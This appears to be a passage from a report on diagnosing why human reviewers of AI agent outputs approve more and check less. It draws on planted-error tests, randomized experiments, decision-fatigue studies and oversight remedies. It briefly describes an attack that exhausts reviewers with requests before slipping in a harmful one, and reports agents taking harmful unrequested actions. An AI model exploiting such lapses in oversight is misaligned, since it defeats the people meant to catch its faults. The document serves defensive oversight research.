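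Planting errors can also raise the detection rate it is supposed to measure. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. They then added 50 trials with planted Ts to 250 ordinary ones, which raised the overall share to 25%. The students found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials, with hardly any extra false alarms.

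The benefit depended on which targets the researchers planted. In a second experiment, people searched for both Ts and Os. When all the planted targets were the same letter, people got better at finding that letter but not the other. A final experiment showed that planting targets could help even without feedback, which suggests that planting works mainly by making the targets seem more common.

A team that plants only leaked passwords may therefore make its reviewers better at spotting leaked passwords without improving their detection of other security faults. Becker and colleagues suggest that showing airport screeners a varied set of weapons might teach them to look for weapons in general, but nobody has yet shown this.

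To measure detection without raising it, an investigator should plant far fewer errors than occur naturally. Even the mammogram study, which added only 100 cases over nine months, raised the share of cancers from about 0.3% to about 1%. If real errors are that rare, the investigator can at least keep the rate and mix of planted errors the same in every period. The measured detection rate may then be too high throughout, but a fall from one year to the next will still be evidence that reviewers are catching a smaller share of errors.

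US airports also test screeners with real threat items instead of projected images. Testers try to smuggle the items through live checkpoints, and GAO reports that a screener who misses one must stop doing that job until they complete retraining. A software team could do something similar by having a colleague submit a faulty change through the agent's normal account, with an automatic block on merging it.

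## Changing reliability, workload, rest or appearance and watching the response

Planted errors tell an investigator how many faults a reviewer catches, but not why the reviewer catches fewer than before. To find out why, the investigator can change one thing about the work and measure the detection rate again. The explanations predict different responses:

| Change | Learned reliability | Reflex | Overload |
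|---|---|---|---|
| The system gets worse, but its requests look the same | Scrutiny rises once the reviewer knows of enough faults | Little change until a fault causes a shock | Little change while the queue stays the same |
| The queue shortens | Rises slightly, for outputs that were almost worth checking | Little change | Rises quickly |
| The reviewer returns from a week off | Little change, unless the system may have changed | Habituation: rises, then falls again. Habit: little change | Little change if the queue is as long as before |
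| The prompt looks different, with the same risk | No change | Rises, then fades | No change, unless the new prompt is quicker to read |
| A new version with no record replaces the old one | Rises, then falls as a record builds up | Little change if the requests look the same | Little change |

Changing the appearance is a better test of whether a reviewer approves by reflex than giving them a break, because rest also helps a reviewer who is tired. Introducing a new version of the system is more useful for testing whether approval comes from learned trust.

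How far scrutiny should rise for a new version depends on how well the old version's record predicts the new one's reliability. A reviewer who starts with a Beta(2, 8) prior and sees 100 fault-free outputs estimates the error rate at 1.8%. If the reviewer ignores that record for the new version, the estimate returns to 20%, and they should inspect the next 22 outputs even if all are sound. If they count each old output as a tenth of a new one, the estimate is 10%, and 12 inspections are enough. A reviewer with good reason to think the new version is at least as reliable need not inspect any. The investigator should therefore ask reviewers what they expect of the new version before it arrives.

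### Assigning the changes at random

If a manager changes the prompts for everyone on the same Monday and detection improves, something else that happened that week could be the cause. Staggering the change helps to rule this out. For example, the investigator could randomly divide 12 reviewers into four groups of three and give the new prompts to one more group every two weeks. A product launch would affect all four groups at once, while an effect of the new prompts should appear in each group after it receives them.

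If each reviewer handles 40 outputs a day and one output in 50 contains a planted fault, a group of three sees only 24 planted faults in two working weeks. Pooling the four groups gives 96 in each of the two-week periods before and after the change. That is well above the 36 or so needed in each period to detect an increase from 50% to 80% in the share of faults caught.

The investigator should show each reviewer only one prompt design, rather than varying the design from prompt to prompt. If a reviewer saw both designs, the new one could renew their attention to the old one and hide part of the new design's effect.

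An experiment can vary workload from day to day, because overload should change a reviewer's behavior quickly. Each morning, the software could randomly assign a reviewer 20 or 40 outputs, drawn at random from the same pool so that the mix stays the same.

To test the effect of a break, a manager could take each reviewer off reviewing for a week, in random order, and give them other work that is equally tiring. A habituated reviewer should inspect more carefully on returning, but a tired one should not.

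Companies can give a new version to randomly chosen reviewers first. The investigator should plant the same faults in the outputs both groups review, since the new version may really be better. If it is worse, the staggered release also shows how reviewers respond to failure. Nobody should deliberately make a live system worse, but the investigator can raise the share of planted faults for a few days and tell reviewers which ones they missed. Reviewers who know about the tests may reasonably attribute the extra faults to the tests rather than the system.

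The investigator should also count how many sound outputs reviewers reject, because a failure may make them suspicious of every output. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed an experiment in which 244 people judged art with AI advice. Those who did better when the advice was wrong tended to do worse when it was right.

### When a slow response to failure is rational

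Suppose the reviewer with 100 fault-free outputs always finds out whether an output was sound, even if they approved it unread. The system then gets worse, and 3 of the next 10 outputs are faulty. The reviewer now estimates the error rate as:

(2 + 3) ÷ (10 + 110) = 4.2%

This is still below the checking threshold of 6.25%, so the reviewer should continue to approve outputs unread. To an observer, the reviewer would seem to have stopped paying attention. If 30% of outputs continued to be faulty, the estimate would pass the threshold about 21 outputs after the change.

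A reviewer who counts only the last 20 outputs estimates a fault rate of 17% (5 ÷ 30) and should be checking. This reviewer should never have stopped checking, because 20 fault-free outputs lower the estimate only to 6.7%. A reviewer who counts the last 30 would have stopped at 5% and resumed at the first fault, when the estimate rose to 7.5%.

The right response depends on whether the system's reliability can change. Suppose a change just before the ten outputs would make the old record worthless and return the reviewer to Beta(2, 8). The probability of exactly three faults in ten would then be 14.9%, compared with 0.15% if reliability had not changed. Seeing the three faults therefore multiplies the odds of a change by about 96.

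| Chance of a change, before seeing the faults | Chance after seeing them | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 14.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 6.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 4.4% |

The reviewer should resume checking if they think the chance of a change is at least about 1 in 870. If a company updates its model once every 1,000 outputs, the chance that an update falls within any particular ten outputs is 1 in 100. A reviewer who knew this and still did not resume checking would be responding too slowly. Someone who had used the same software for years without it changing might be right to wait.

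An investigator could tell a random half of the reviewers that the system receives regular updates. If reviewers are learning from the system's record, those told about the updates should respond sooner to faults. If they approve out of habit, the information should make little difference.

All this assumes that reviewers learn about the faults. If they don't, like the participants who got no feedback from Jones and colleagues, a slow response doesn't show how they weigh evidence. The investigator should therefore ask reviewers to estimate the error rate before and after the change. If their estimates rise well above the threshold but they inspect no more than before, reflex or overload is more likely.

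### What people do when a system gets worse

Liu also reanalysed an experiment by Chong and colleagues in which 100 people chose chess moves with advice from an AI. After the first 20 of 30 trials, the share of good advice fell from 80% to 20% for one group and rose from 20% to 80% for the other.

| Trials, in the group whose advice got worse | Good advice | Good final choices |
|---|---|---|
| 11–20 | 80% | 69.6% |
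| 21–25 | 20% | 20.8% |
| 26–30 | 20% | 32.8% |

The moves people chose before seeing the advice did not get worse in the same way, so the advice probably caused the decline. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have gone from 80% good choices to 20%, so participants seem to have followed the bad advice almost completely at first. They then began to adapt, unless the last five positions were easier. Of the 48 participants who had done well enough earlier for a fair comparison, only about four returned to 90% of their previous performance.

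Even this slow adaptation doesn't prove that people were following the AI by reflex. Suppose a participant started with a Beta(2, 8) prior for the AI's error rate, found out after each trial whether the advice was good, and gave every trial equal weight. That participant would estimate the error rate at 20% after trial 20 and 35% after trial 30. They would still think the AI was right about two times in three, although it had been wrong in eight of the last ten trials.

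People's stated trust may not change at all when an automated system's accuracy changes. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) had people judge whether an image contained more blue or more orange squares, then showed them an automated answer and let them change their own. Over 300 trials, the automated answers' accuracy rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other.

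The analysis covered 80 people. Over time, the first group switched to the automation's answer slightly more often when it disagreed with them, and the second group slightly less often. The two trends differed significantly from each other, though neither was statistically significant on its own. Trust ratings did not follow reliability in either group, so a survey about trust could miss a change in how much people rely on a system.

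But people could have changed how often they switched without learning anything about the automation, because they are probably less sure of an answer when it is wrong. Suppose a participant is right 65% of the time, and switches in 60% of disagreements when wrong but only 40% when right. A perfect system disagrees only when the participant is wrong, so the participant switches in 60% of disagreements. A system that is right half the time disagrees mostly when the participant is right, so the participant switches in only 47%. The trends in the experiment were roughly 10 to 15 points over the six blocks of trials, so this 13-point difference could explain them. Planting faults of the same difficulty in both periods avoids the problem.

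Trust can also recover within seconds. In a driving experiment in *How Can I Trust You?*, 20 people trusted the automation less after its first failure. Their trust was rising again 10 seconds after the second failure ended. A researcher who measured trust once a week could miss both the fall and the recovery.

Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, tested a chatbot that estimates how much its user trusts it. Five people used it for hiring tasks, five for financial tasks and five for legal tasks, over a total of 144 steps. The researchers sometimes secretly made the chatbot's answers worse. The estimate of trust, based mainly on whether people accepted the answers, did not change after 16 of 25 such drops in quality. Among people without a financial background who did the financial tasks, the estimate rose slightly on average.

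These people may have overlooked the flaws, or noticed them and decided they were unimportant. Participants said they tolerated incomplete answers to open-ended questions but not errors where precision mattered. An observer judged the severity of each flaw, so the ratings do not measure how much it harmed the answer. Each person completed only about ten steps, which gave them little experience for judging reliability. Ding and colleagues designed the study to find problems in the testbed, not to establish causes.

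The testbed also displayed a warning to verify the output carefully when it estimated that someone trusted the chatbot too much. When this warning appeared without any other intervention, estimated trust stayed the same in 21 of 26 steps. People may have become habituated to the warning, but it also did not identify what was wrong with the particular answer.

### Parole decisions and the order of cases

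The best-known evidence that breaks affect decisions comes from parole hearings in Israel. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) examined 1,112 rulings by eight judges over 50 days. Two food breaks divided each day into three sessions. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favour fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after a break.

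Danziger and colleagues suggested that repeated decisions had mentally depleted the judges, who then took the easier option and refused. Favourable rulings took longer than refusals, 7.4 minutes on average compared with 5.2, and their written verdicts were nearly twice as long. For someone reviewing an AI's outputs, approving is usually easier, so the same kind of fatigue would make approvals rise during a session.

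This interpretation depends on whether the order of cases was unrelated to their merits. According to Danziger and colleagues, the order usually depended on when prisoners' lawyers arrived, and judges chose when to take a break without knowing the details of the next case. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard replied in the same year that the order was not random. People involved in the hearings told them that the board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and that prisoners without lawyers usually went last. In their data, prisoners without lawyers succeeded 15% of the time, and those with lawyers 35%.

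On those figures, hearing every prisoner without a lawyer last would reduce the success rate from 35% to 15%. That drop could be mistaken for some fatigue, but it is too small to explain a fall from 65% to nearly zero. Danziger and colleagues still found a decline after adjusting for lawyers, though Glöckner (2016) points out in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* that they did not report whether it was as large.

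Glöckner showed that a consistent judge could produce a similar decline. In his simulation, the judge has a rough time limit for each session and postpones any case that would exceed it. Favourable rulings take longer, so the judge is more likely to postpone those cases. With five minutes left, 12% of the favourable cases would fit, compared with 46% of the unfavourable ones. If 36% of all cases deserve a favourable ruling, about 13% of the cases that fit deserve one. The judge hears the postponed cases first after the break, which raises the rate of favourable rulings at the start of the next session.

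The simulation requires the judge to have some idea of how long the next case will take. When Glöckner removed this foresight, he could still produce a decline of roughly 15% by copying two features of the original data: rulings resembled the ones just before them, and the researchers had dropped the last 5% of cases in each session. With neither foresight nor these features, the decline disappeared. His explanation is therefore possible, but the simulation does not show that judges planned their sessions this way.

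Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), including two researchers from the original study, collected new data from the same setting for *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*. Across 804 rulings, the success rate fell from about 60% to about 30% as the number of cases since the last break increased. This is at most half the original decline, possibly because Meier and colleagues kept the last cases in each session. The pattern remained after they accounted for lawyers, and they found little evidence that judges were aiming for a particular session length.

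Officials told Meier and colleagues that the prison service had set the order at random, which conflicts with both earlier accounts. The new data make it harder to dismiss the whole decline as an artefact, but they do not show that fatigue caused it, because hunger or mood could also change during a session.

Code reviewers can create a similar pattern by choosing what to review before lunch. Suppose 40% of changes are quick to review and 95% of those deserve approval, while the rest are slow to review and 75% of those deserve it. A reviewer who takes changes as they come approves 83%. If the reviewer saves the slow ones until after lunch, the approval rate rises to 95% just before the break and falls to 75% just after it. The reviewer inspects every change with the same care, but the shift looks like fatigue followed by recovery. To prevent this, the software can present changes in random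 order and record any that the reviewer postpones.

### Nurses at the start and end of a shift

*No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) uses a better way to compare tired and rested people. The researchers collected records of 231,076 phone calls at a Swedish medical advice service, where 174 nurses rated how urgently callers needed care. They committed to their hypotheses and methods before seeing the data, so they could not choose whichever comparison happened to show fatigue.

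In the afternoon, nurses finishing a morning shift and nurses who had just started took calls from the same queue in effectively random order. The morning nurses had worked for an average of 6.5 hours and handled about 26 calls, compared with 0.6 hours and four calls for the afternoon nurses. If fatigue led nurses to take mental shortcuts, the morning nurses should have given their own most common rating for that type of call more often. They should also have rated calls as more urgent, since it is safer to send a caller for care than to miss something serious.

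The difference was small on both measures. The odds that a nurse gave their usual rating were 7% higher at the end of a shift, with a 95% credible interval from 6% lower to 20% higher. For a nurse who gave the usual rating half the time, 20% higher odds would raise that to about 55%. Andersson and colleagues also compared calls just before and after breaks of 8 to 40 minutes. Nurses were slightly less likely to give their usual rating before a break than after it, which is the opposite of the prediction. This difference could also be due to chance.

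The researchers calculated that the data were at least 22 times more likely if fatigue had no effect than if it had the predicted effect. These ratios probably overstate the evidence, because the alternative hypothesis allowed for implausibly large effects. The credible intervals are more informative, and they rule out large effects on these ratings but not small ones.

The study also shows why time of day is a poor measure of fatigue. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls around 8 in the morning, 19.3% around 6 in the evening and 21.1% around midnight. People may call about different problems at night, when ordinary clinics are closed, so the increase may not be due to fatigue.

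Andersson and colleagues did not measure whether the ratings were correct or how tired the nurses felt. The nurses used software that guided them through callers' symptoms, which may have protected them from the effects of fatigue. Each call was a conversation with a different person, so the result may apply better to detailed code review than to a hundred similar permission prompts.

A software company with overlapping shifts could use the same comparison. It would randomly assign outputs from one queue to reviewers finishing a shift and reviewers starting one, and plant the same kinds of fault in both sets. If the reviewers finishing their shift caught fewer faults, tiredness would be a likely cause. To rule out differences between the people in each group, the company should have every reviewer alternate between the two shifts.

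## Combining the evidence into a verdict

### An invented case

In an invented example, ten people at a company each review 40 of an AI agent's outputs a day. At first, 20% of the outputs are faulty. The reviewers stop 80% of the faulty outputs and 5% of the sound ones, so they approve 80% of all outputs. A year later, they approve 87.5%.

The manager asks independent auditors to examine a random sample of all outputs, approved and rejected, without seeing the reviewers' decisions. They find that the error rate has fallen to 15%. Reviewers who worked exactly as before would now approve:

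0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.20 = 83.75%

Better outputs therefore explain 3.75 of the 7.5 points. The other half could come from reviewers who approve some outputs unread and review the rest as before. An unread output is certain to get approval, while a reviewed one has an 83.75% chance, so:

unread share = (87.5 − 83.75) ÷ (100 − 83.75) = 23%

If reviewers skip at random, they should catch 62% of planted errors (77% of 80%) instead of 80%. They would then approve 58 faulty outputs per 1,000, up from 40, even though the agent makes fewer mistakes than before.

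The even split depends on which change the manager counts first. If reviewers had begun skipping 23% of outputs while the error rate was still 20%, approval would have risen by 4.6 points, and the better outputs would have added only 2.9 points. "About half" is therefore a fair but rough summary.

The size of the audit matters more. A sample of 400 outputs gives a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so the true error rate could be as low as 11.5%, which would mean reviewers skip 8% of outputs, or as high as 18.5%, which would mean they skip 34%.

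Skipping at random is also not the only behaviour that fits. Each of these would produce an approval rate of 87.5% at an error rate of 15%:

| What reviewers now do | Planted errors stopped | Sound controls stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Approve 23% of outputs unread, at random | 62% | 3.8% |
| Catch as many faults, but reject fewer sound outputs | 80% | 0.6% |
| Read everything, but want stronger evidence before rejecting | 70% | 2.4% |
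| Approve the safest 47% of outputs unread | 70% | 2.4% |

The last row assumes that 4% of the safest outputs are faulty and that the company plants errors in safe and risky outputs in the same proportions as real faults.

Suppose the company plants 100 errors and the reviewers stop 61. That result is about 13,000 times as likely if they catch 62% of faults as if they catch 80%, so they have not just become better at recognising sound outputs. It is only about six times as likely at 62% as at 70%, which leaves two other possibilities open. If reviewers were skipping only the safest outputs, they would miss every error planted there and still catch 80% of the rest, but in the invented data they catch about 61% in both groups. If they were reading everything, the log would have no cluster of almost instant approvals, but about a fifth of all decisions fall in one.

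An investigator can multiply ratios like these only when the measurements are independent. In the GitHub study, for example, approvals, comments and word counts overlapped too much to serve as three separate signs of carelessness.

The manager still doesn't know why reviewers skip. The company randomly varies the length of the queue, and reviewers catch 62 of 100 planted errors on quiet days and 60 of 100 on busy ones. If overload were the cause, they should have caught nearly 80 on quiet days. The company then changes the look of the approval page without adding information about risk. Reviewers catch 76 of 100 in the first two weeks and 66 of 100 two months later. Habituation predicts this rise and partial relapse.

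### Whether the skipping was justified

An inspection takes 3 minutes and catches 80% of faults. If a missed fault takes 60 minutes to repair, the checking threshold is 6.25%, and the error rate of 15% is well above it. Each skipped inspection saves 3 minutes but adds an average of 7.2 minutes of repairs. Over 1,000 outputs, the company loses about 16 hours from the 231 skipped inspections.

If a missed fault takes only 20 minutes to repair, the threshold is 18.75%. Each skipped inspection then saves a net 0.6 minutes, or a little over two hours per 1,000 outputs. In this case the reviewers are inspecting too much. They were right to check everything when the error rate was 20%, but at 15% they should do little more than spot checks.

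The verdict changes when a fault wastes 25 minutes, but the approvals, planted errors and experiments don't show how much time a fault wastes. Two companies could therefore have the same records and the same habits, but only one would have a problem, because their faults waste different amounts of time.

It also matters which outputs people skip. If the reviewers had skipped only the safest 47% of outputs, which had an error rate of 4%, they would have been right to skip them even with 60-minute faults. They would have skipped twice as many outputs as the random skippers and approved fewer faulty ones (45 per 1,000 instead of 58).

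### Whether a habit can be well founded

Learning and reflex can go together, as with the junior doctor who judged an alert irrelevant once and then kept dismissing it. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, give a reason to expect this. They model people as making the best use of limited time and mental capacity. On their account, the best way to make a decision is the method with the highest value of:

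expected benefit of the result − expected cost of the time and mental effort

Deciding whether to inspect an output also takes time. Suppose a reviewer needs half a minute to make that decision carefully. With 20-minute faults, a wrong decision loses 0.6 minutes, so a fixed rule that is right nine times in ten loses an average of only 0.06 minutes per output, far less than the half minute spent on careful thought. With 60-minute faults, a wrong decision loses 4.2 minutes. The same rule then loses 0.42 minutes per output, which is still slightly better than deciding carefully, but a rule that is right only eight times in ten loses 0.84 minutes, which is worse.

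Lieder and Griffiths think evolution, learning and development have usually found a good simple rule in advance, so their account doesn't require people to do this calculation each time they decide. A reviewer who approves documentation changes without thinking may therefore be following a rule they worked out months ago.

The theory can easily excuse too much, because almost any neglect looks rational if inspection is unpleasant enough. At an error rate of 15% with 60-minute faults, skipping an inspection is justified only if its total burden, measured in minutes, is more than 7.2 instead of 3. Anyone defending the reviewers on these grounds needs separate evidence that mental strain accounts for the extra 4.2 minutes. Lieder and Griffiths say they are offering a method for building models of the mind, not a new standard for judging people. People also don't always think too little. Lieder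 and Griffiths cite research in which people making simple perceptual decisions gathered more information than the best trade-off between speed and accuracy required.

So there are two separate questions: how a reviewer came to check less, and whether checking less is warranted. Any answer to one can go with any answer to the other:

| Why the reviewer checks less | Warranted | Not warranted |
|---|---|---|
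| Evidence of reliability | Hundreds of formatting changes have been sound | A lucky run of sound outputs hid a 10% error rate |
| Reflex | Every browser warning is a false alarm | Some phone apps ask for dangerous permissions |
| Overload | Other urgent work is worth more than the repairs | Nobody has time to read commands that could delete data |

The cause still matters when the reflex is harmless, because it affects what people will do next. Suppose an update raises the error rate to 30% in the company where faults take 20 minutes to repair. Each skipped inspection now loses 1.8 minutes. Reviewers who had been following the evidence should start checking again once they learn of enough faults, but those who approve by reflex may not.

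### Checking less without obvious harm

In breast screening, experts checked less as a session went on but did not clearly do worse. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, analysed the decisions of 360 experts who read the mammograms of more than a million women in England. At the start of a session, the experts took 74 seconds per woman and recalled 4.66% for further tests. After 200 women without a break of at least 20 minutes, they took 55 seconds and recalled 3.24%. If not recalling a woman counts as approval, the approval rate rose from 95.3% to 96.8% while the time spent on each case fell by about a quarter.

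The experts recalled fewer women later in the session, as tired readers might, but the women they stopped recalling were mostly healthy. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found no significant fall in cancers detected. Easier cases late in the session can't explain the drop, because it also appeared when a second expert read the same mammograms in reverse order. The experts seem to have become more reluctant to recall women without becoming worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue.

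The evidence on cancer detection is less reassuring than the headline result, though. Within the study's margin of error, detection could have fallen by about a fifth over 200 mammograms. An earlier Norwegian study of 610,104 women, summarised by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, found a small fall. Over the first 100 cases, radiologists detected 0.2 fewer cancers and made 10 fewer false recalls per 1,000 women. They avoided about 50 false recalls for each additional cancer missed, and whether that is a good exchange depends on how bad each outcome is.

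These results also count against Mitchell and colleagues' suggestion that attention may be waning if reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays constant. The English experts read faster too, but their overall accuracy improved. Shorter reviews are a good reason to plant some errors to check whether reviewers catch them, but not to discipline anyone.

### Choosing a remedy

Mitchell and colleagues list more than 20 ways to support people who oversee AI agents, including audits, breaks, rotation and planted errors. They recommend using several together, since no single one is enough. It is a position paper that draws on earlier research and does not test the package. Combining remedies is sensible when nobody knows the cause, but it costs more and makes it harder to find out which one worked. A diagnosis can narrow the choice:

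| Diagnosis | Remedies that fit | Remedies likely to be wasted |
|---|---|---|
| Less checking is warranted | Small random audits | Forced inspection, rotation |
| Reflex | Fewer prompts, changed presentation | More time for the same prompts |
| Overload | Smaller queues, automatic checks | A new look for the prompts |
| Reviewers don't bear the losses | Different targets and responsibilities | New prompts, smaller queues |

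**Random audits** are useful whatever the diagnosis, because they show whether the system or the stakes have changed. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) count auditing after the fact among three key oversight practices, along with real-time monitoring and steering. In the invented company, auditing 50 of every 1,000 approved outputs takes 150 minutes. About three of the 50 would be faulty. If the auditors caught 80% of those before they did damage, they would save about 158 minutes of repairs, at 60 minutes each. The audit would therefore save about as much time as it takes, or less if the remaining faults were the hardest to spot.

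Some evidence supports showing **fewer prompts**, depending on what replaces them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 of those, the software was approving actions automatically. Some users had chosen this to avoid hundreds of prompts per session, and showing them fewer prompts could keep them from switching off review altogether.

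Anthropic replaced most approval prompts with an automatic check and tested it on the same planted commands it gave 1,053 paid testers. The check blocked 89% of them, while the testers stopped 13.6%. The testers stopped only six commands that the check let through, so using both would have raised the total to 89.6%. Among flagged sessions from real use, 2.4% of those with the automatic check contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval. But users chose which mode to work in, so the tasks may have differed. These results are good evidence for replacing inattentive people with an automatic check on routine commands. They do not show that people read the remaining prompts more carefully, and Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

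According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Microsoft likewise argues that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person. The report also mentions a possible attack in which someone tires reviewers out with requests before submitting a harmful one. Limiting the number of requests would also help against that.

Hospital results from reducing alerts are easy to overrate, including the fall in the pharmacists' override rate after their hospital retired irrelevant alerts. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a medical centre where doctors received 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. A redesign cut the number of alerts by 75%, and acceptance improved. If the hospital kept every significant alert, doctors who always accepted the significant alerts and rejected the rest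 would have gone from accepting 8% of alerts to 32%.

Letting software learn from past approvals is a dangerous way to reduce prompts, because if reviewers approve by reflex, the software will keep repeating their unexamined approvals. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* lists this approach among the proposed remedies for alert fatigue, along with ranking alerts by severity and requiring a reason for overriding serious ones. It reports that each has been shown only to be feasible, and only at single sites.

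**Changing the presentation** is a suitable remedy when approval is a reflex, but the app-store experiment suggests that the novelty wears off. A change that also gives reviewers useful information is probably better. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a prompt to run a setup script, which looks routine but authorises whatever code is inside the script. The prompt could show which files would change. Salerno and colleagues suggest that it should also say whether the action can be undone, with stronger warnings or a further confirmation when it can't. This would direct more attention to actions with higher stakes.

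Making people slow down is less promising. Becker and colleagues list several failed attempts to stop people missing rare targets, including a delay before people could respond and live feedback on which parts of the display they hadn't looked at. Those experiments did not study reviewers who click by reflex, but they are a reason to test a delayed "approve" button before relying on it.

**Smaller queues** are a suitable remedy when reviewers have too much work. In the invented company, inspecting the 231 outputs skipped in every 1,000 would take 11.6 hours and save 27.7 hours of repairs, if each missed fault takes 60 minutes to repair. That saving would justify extra staff if they inspected the outputs. But the reviewers catch no more faults on quiet days, so more staff would mainly mean more people approving outputs by reflex.

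The evidence for **breaks and rotation** is weaker than their popularity suggests. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a study in which airport screeners who worked for 20 minutes at a time detected simulated threats as well as those who could choose when to stop, up to 60 minutes. In breast screening, breaks brought back some of the false alarms. A company could try rotation with half its reviewers and compare how many planted errors each half catches.

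Planting errors can improve reviewers' detection as well as test it. In an eye-tracking experiment by Becker and colleagues, students found 75.6% of rare targets when the researchers added planted ones, compared with 68.0% without them. The students looked sooner at items that resembled the most frequently planted target, but they did not search more of the display. Planting errors may therefore help reviewers who look in the wrong places more than those who do not look at all.

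Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missed planted errors could trigger a break, rotation or retraining for the reviewer. To do this fairly, the company would need to plant many errors per person. If it acted whenever somebody missed at least three out of ten, it would flag 81% of reviewers who catch 62% of faults, but also 32% of those who still catch 80%. A miss also doesn't show which of the three remedies the person needs. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge reviewers' performance.

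**Changing reviewers' targets** is the right remedy when reviewers understand the risk but someone else repairs the faults. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing targets that reward volume and assigning oversight to people who don't benefit from approval. Without such a change, reviewers with more free time may reasonably spend it on whatever their manager rewards.

### What a wrong diagnosis costs

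If the manager decides that the reviewers have wisely learned to trust the agent, and faults really take 60 minutes to repair, the company keeps losing 16 hours per 1,000 outputs. At 400 outputs per working day, that is more than six hours a day. Worse, the manager may use the rising approval rate to justify giving the agent more freedom.

If the manager decides that the reviewers are careless, and faults take only 20 minutes, making them read everything wastes a little over two hours per 1,000 outputs compared with what they do now. It also penalises people for a policy that was saving time. In breast screening, the equivalent mistake would be to enforce breaks, which would lead to more patients being recalled unnecessarily. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues calculate that in a programme screening 2 million women a year, the difference between the recall rates at the start and end of a long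 session amounts to 28,400 unnecessary recalls. Enforced breaks would add fewer than that.

The manager can decide whether to require inspection without knowing exactly how much time a fault wastes. Suppose the only possibilities are 20 and 60 minutes. Per 1,000 outputs, requiring inspection saves 969 minutes if a fault wastes 60 minutes and loses 138 if it wastes 20. Inspection is therefore worth requiring if the chance that a fault wastes 60 minutes is above 138 ÷ (138 + 969), or about 12.5%.

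The company should keep auditing at random even after it concludes that the reviewers' trust was justified, because too much trust is harder to detect than too much suspicion.
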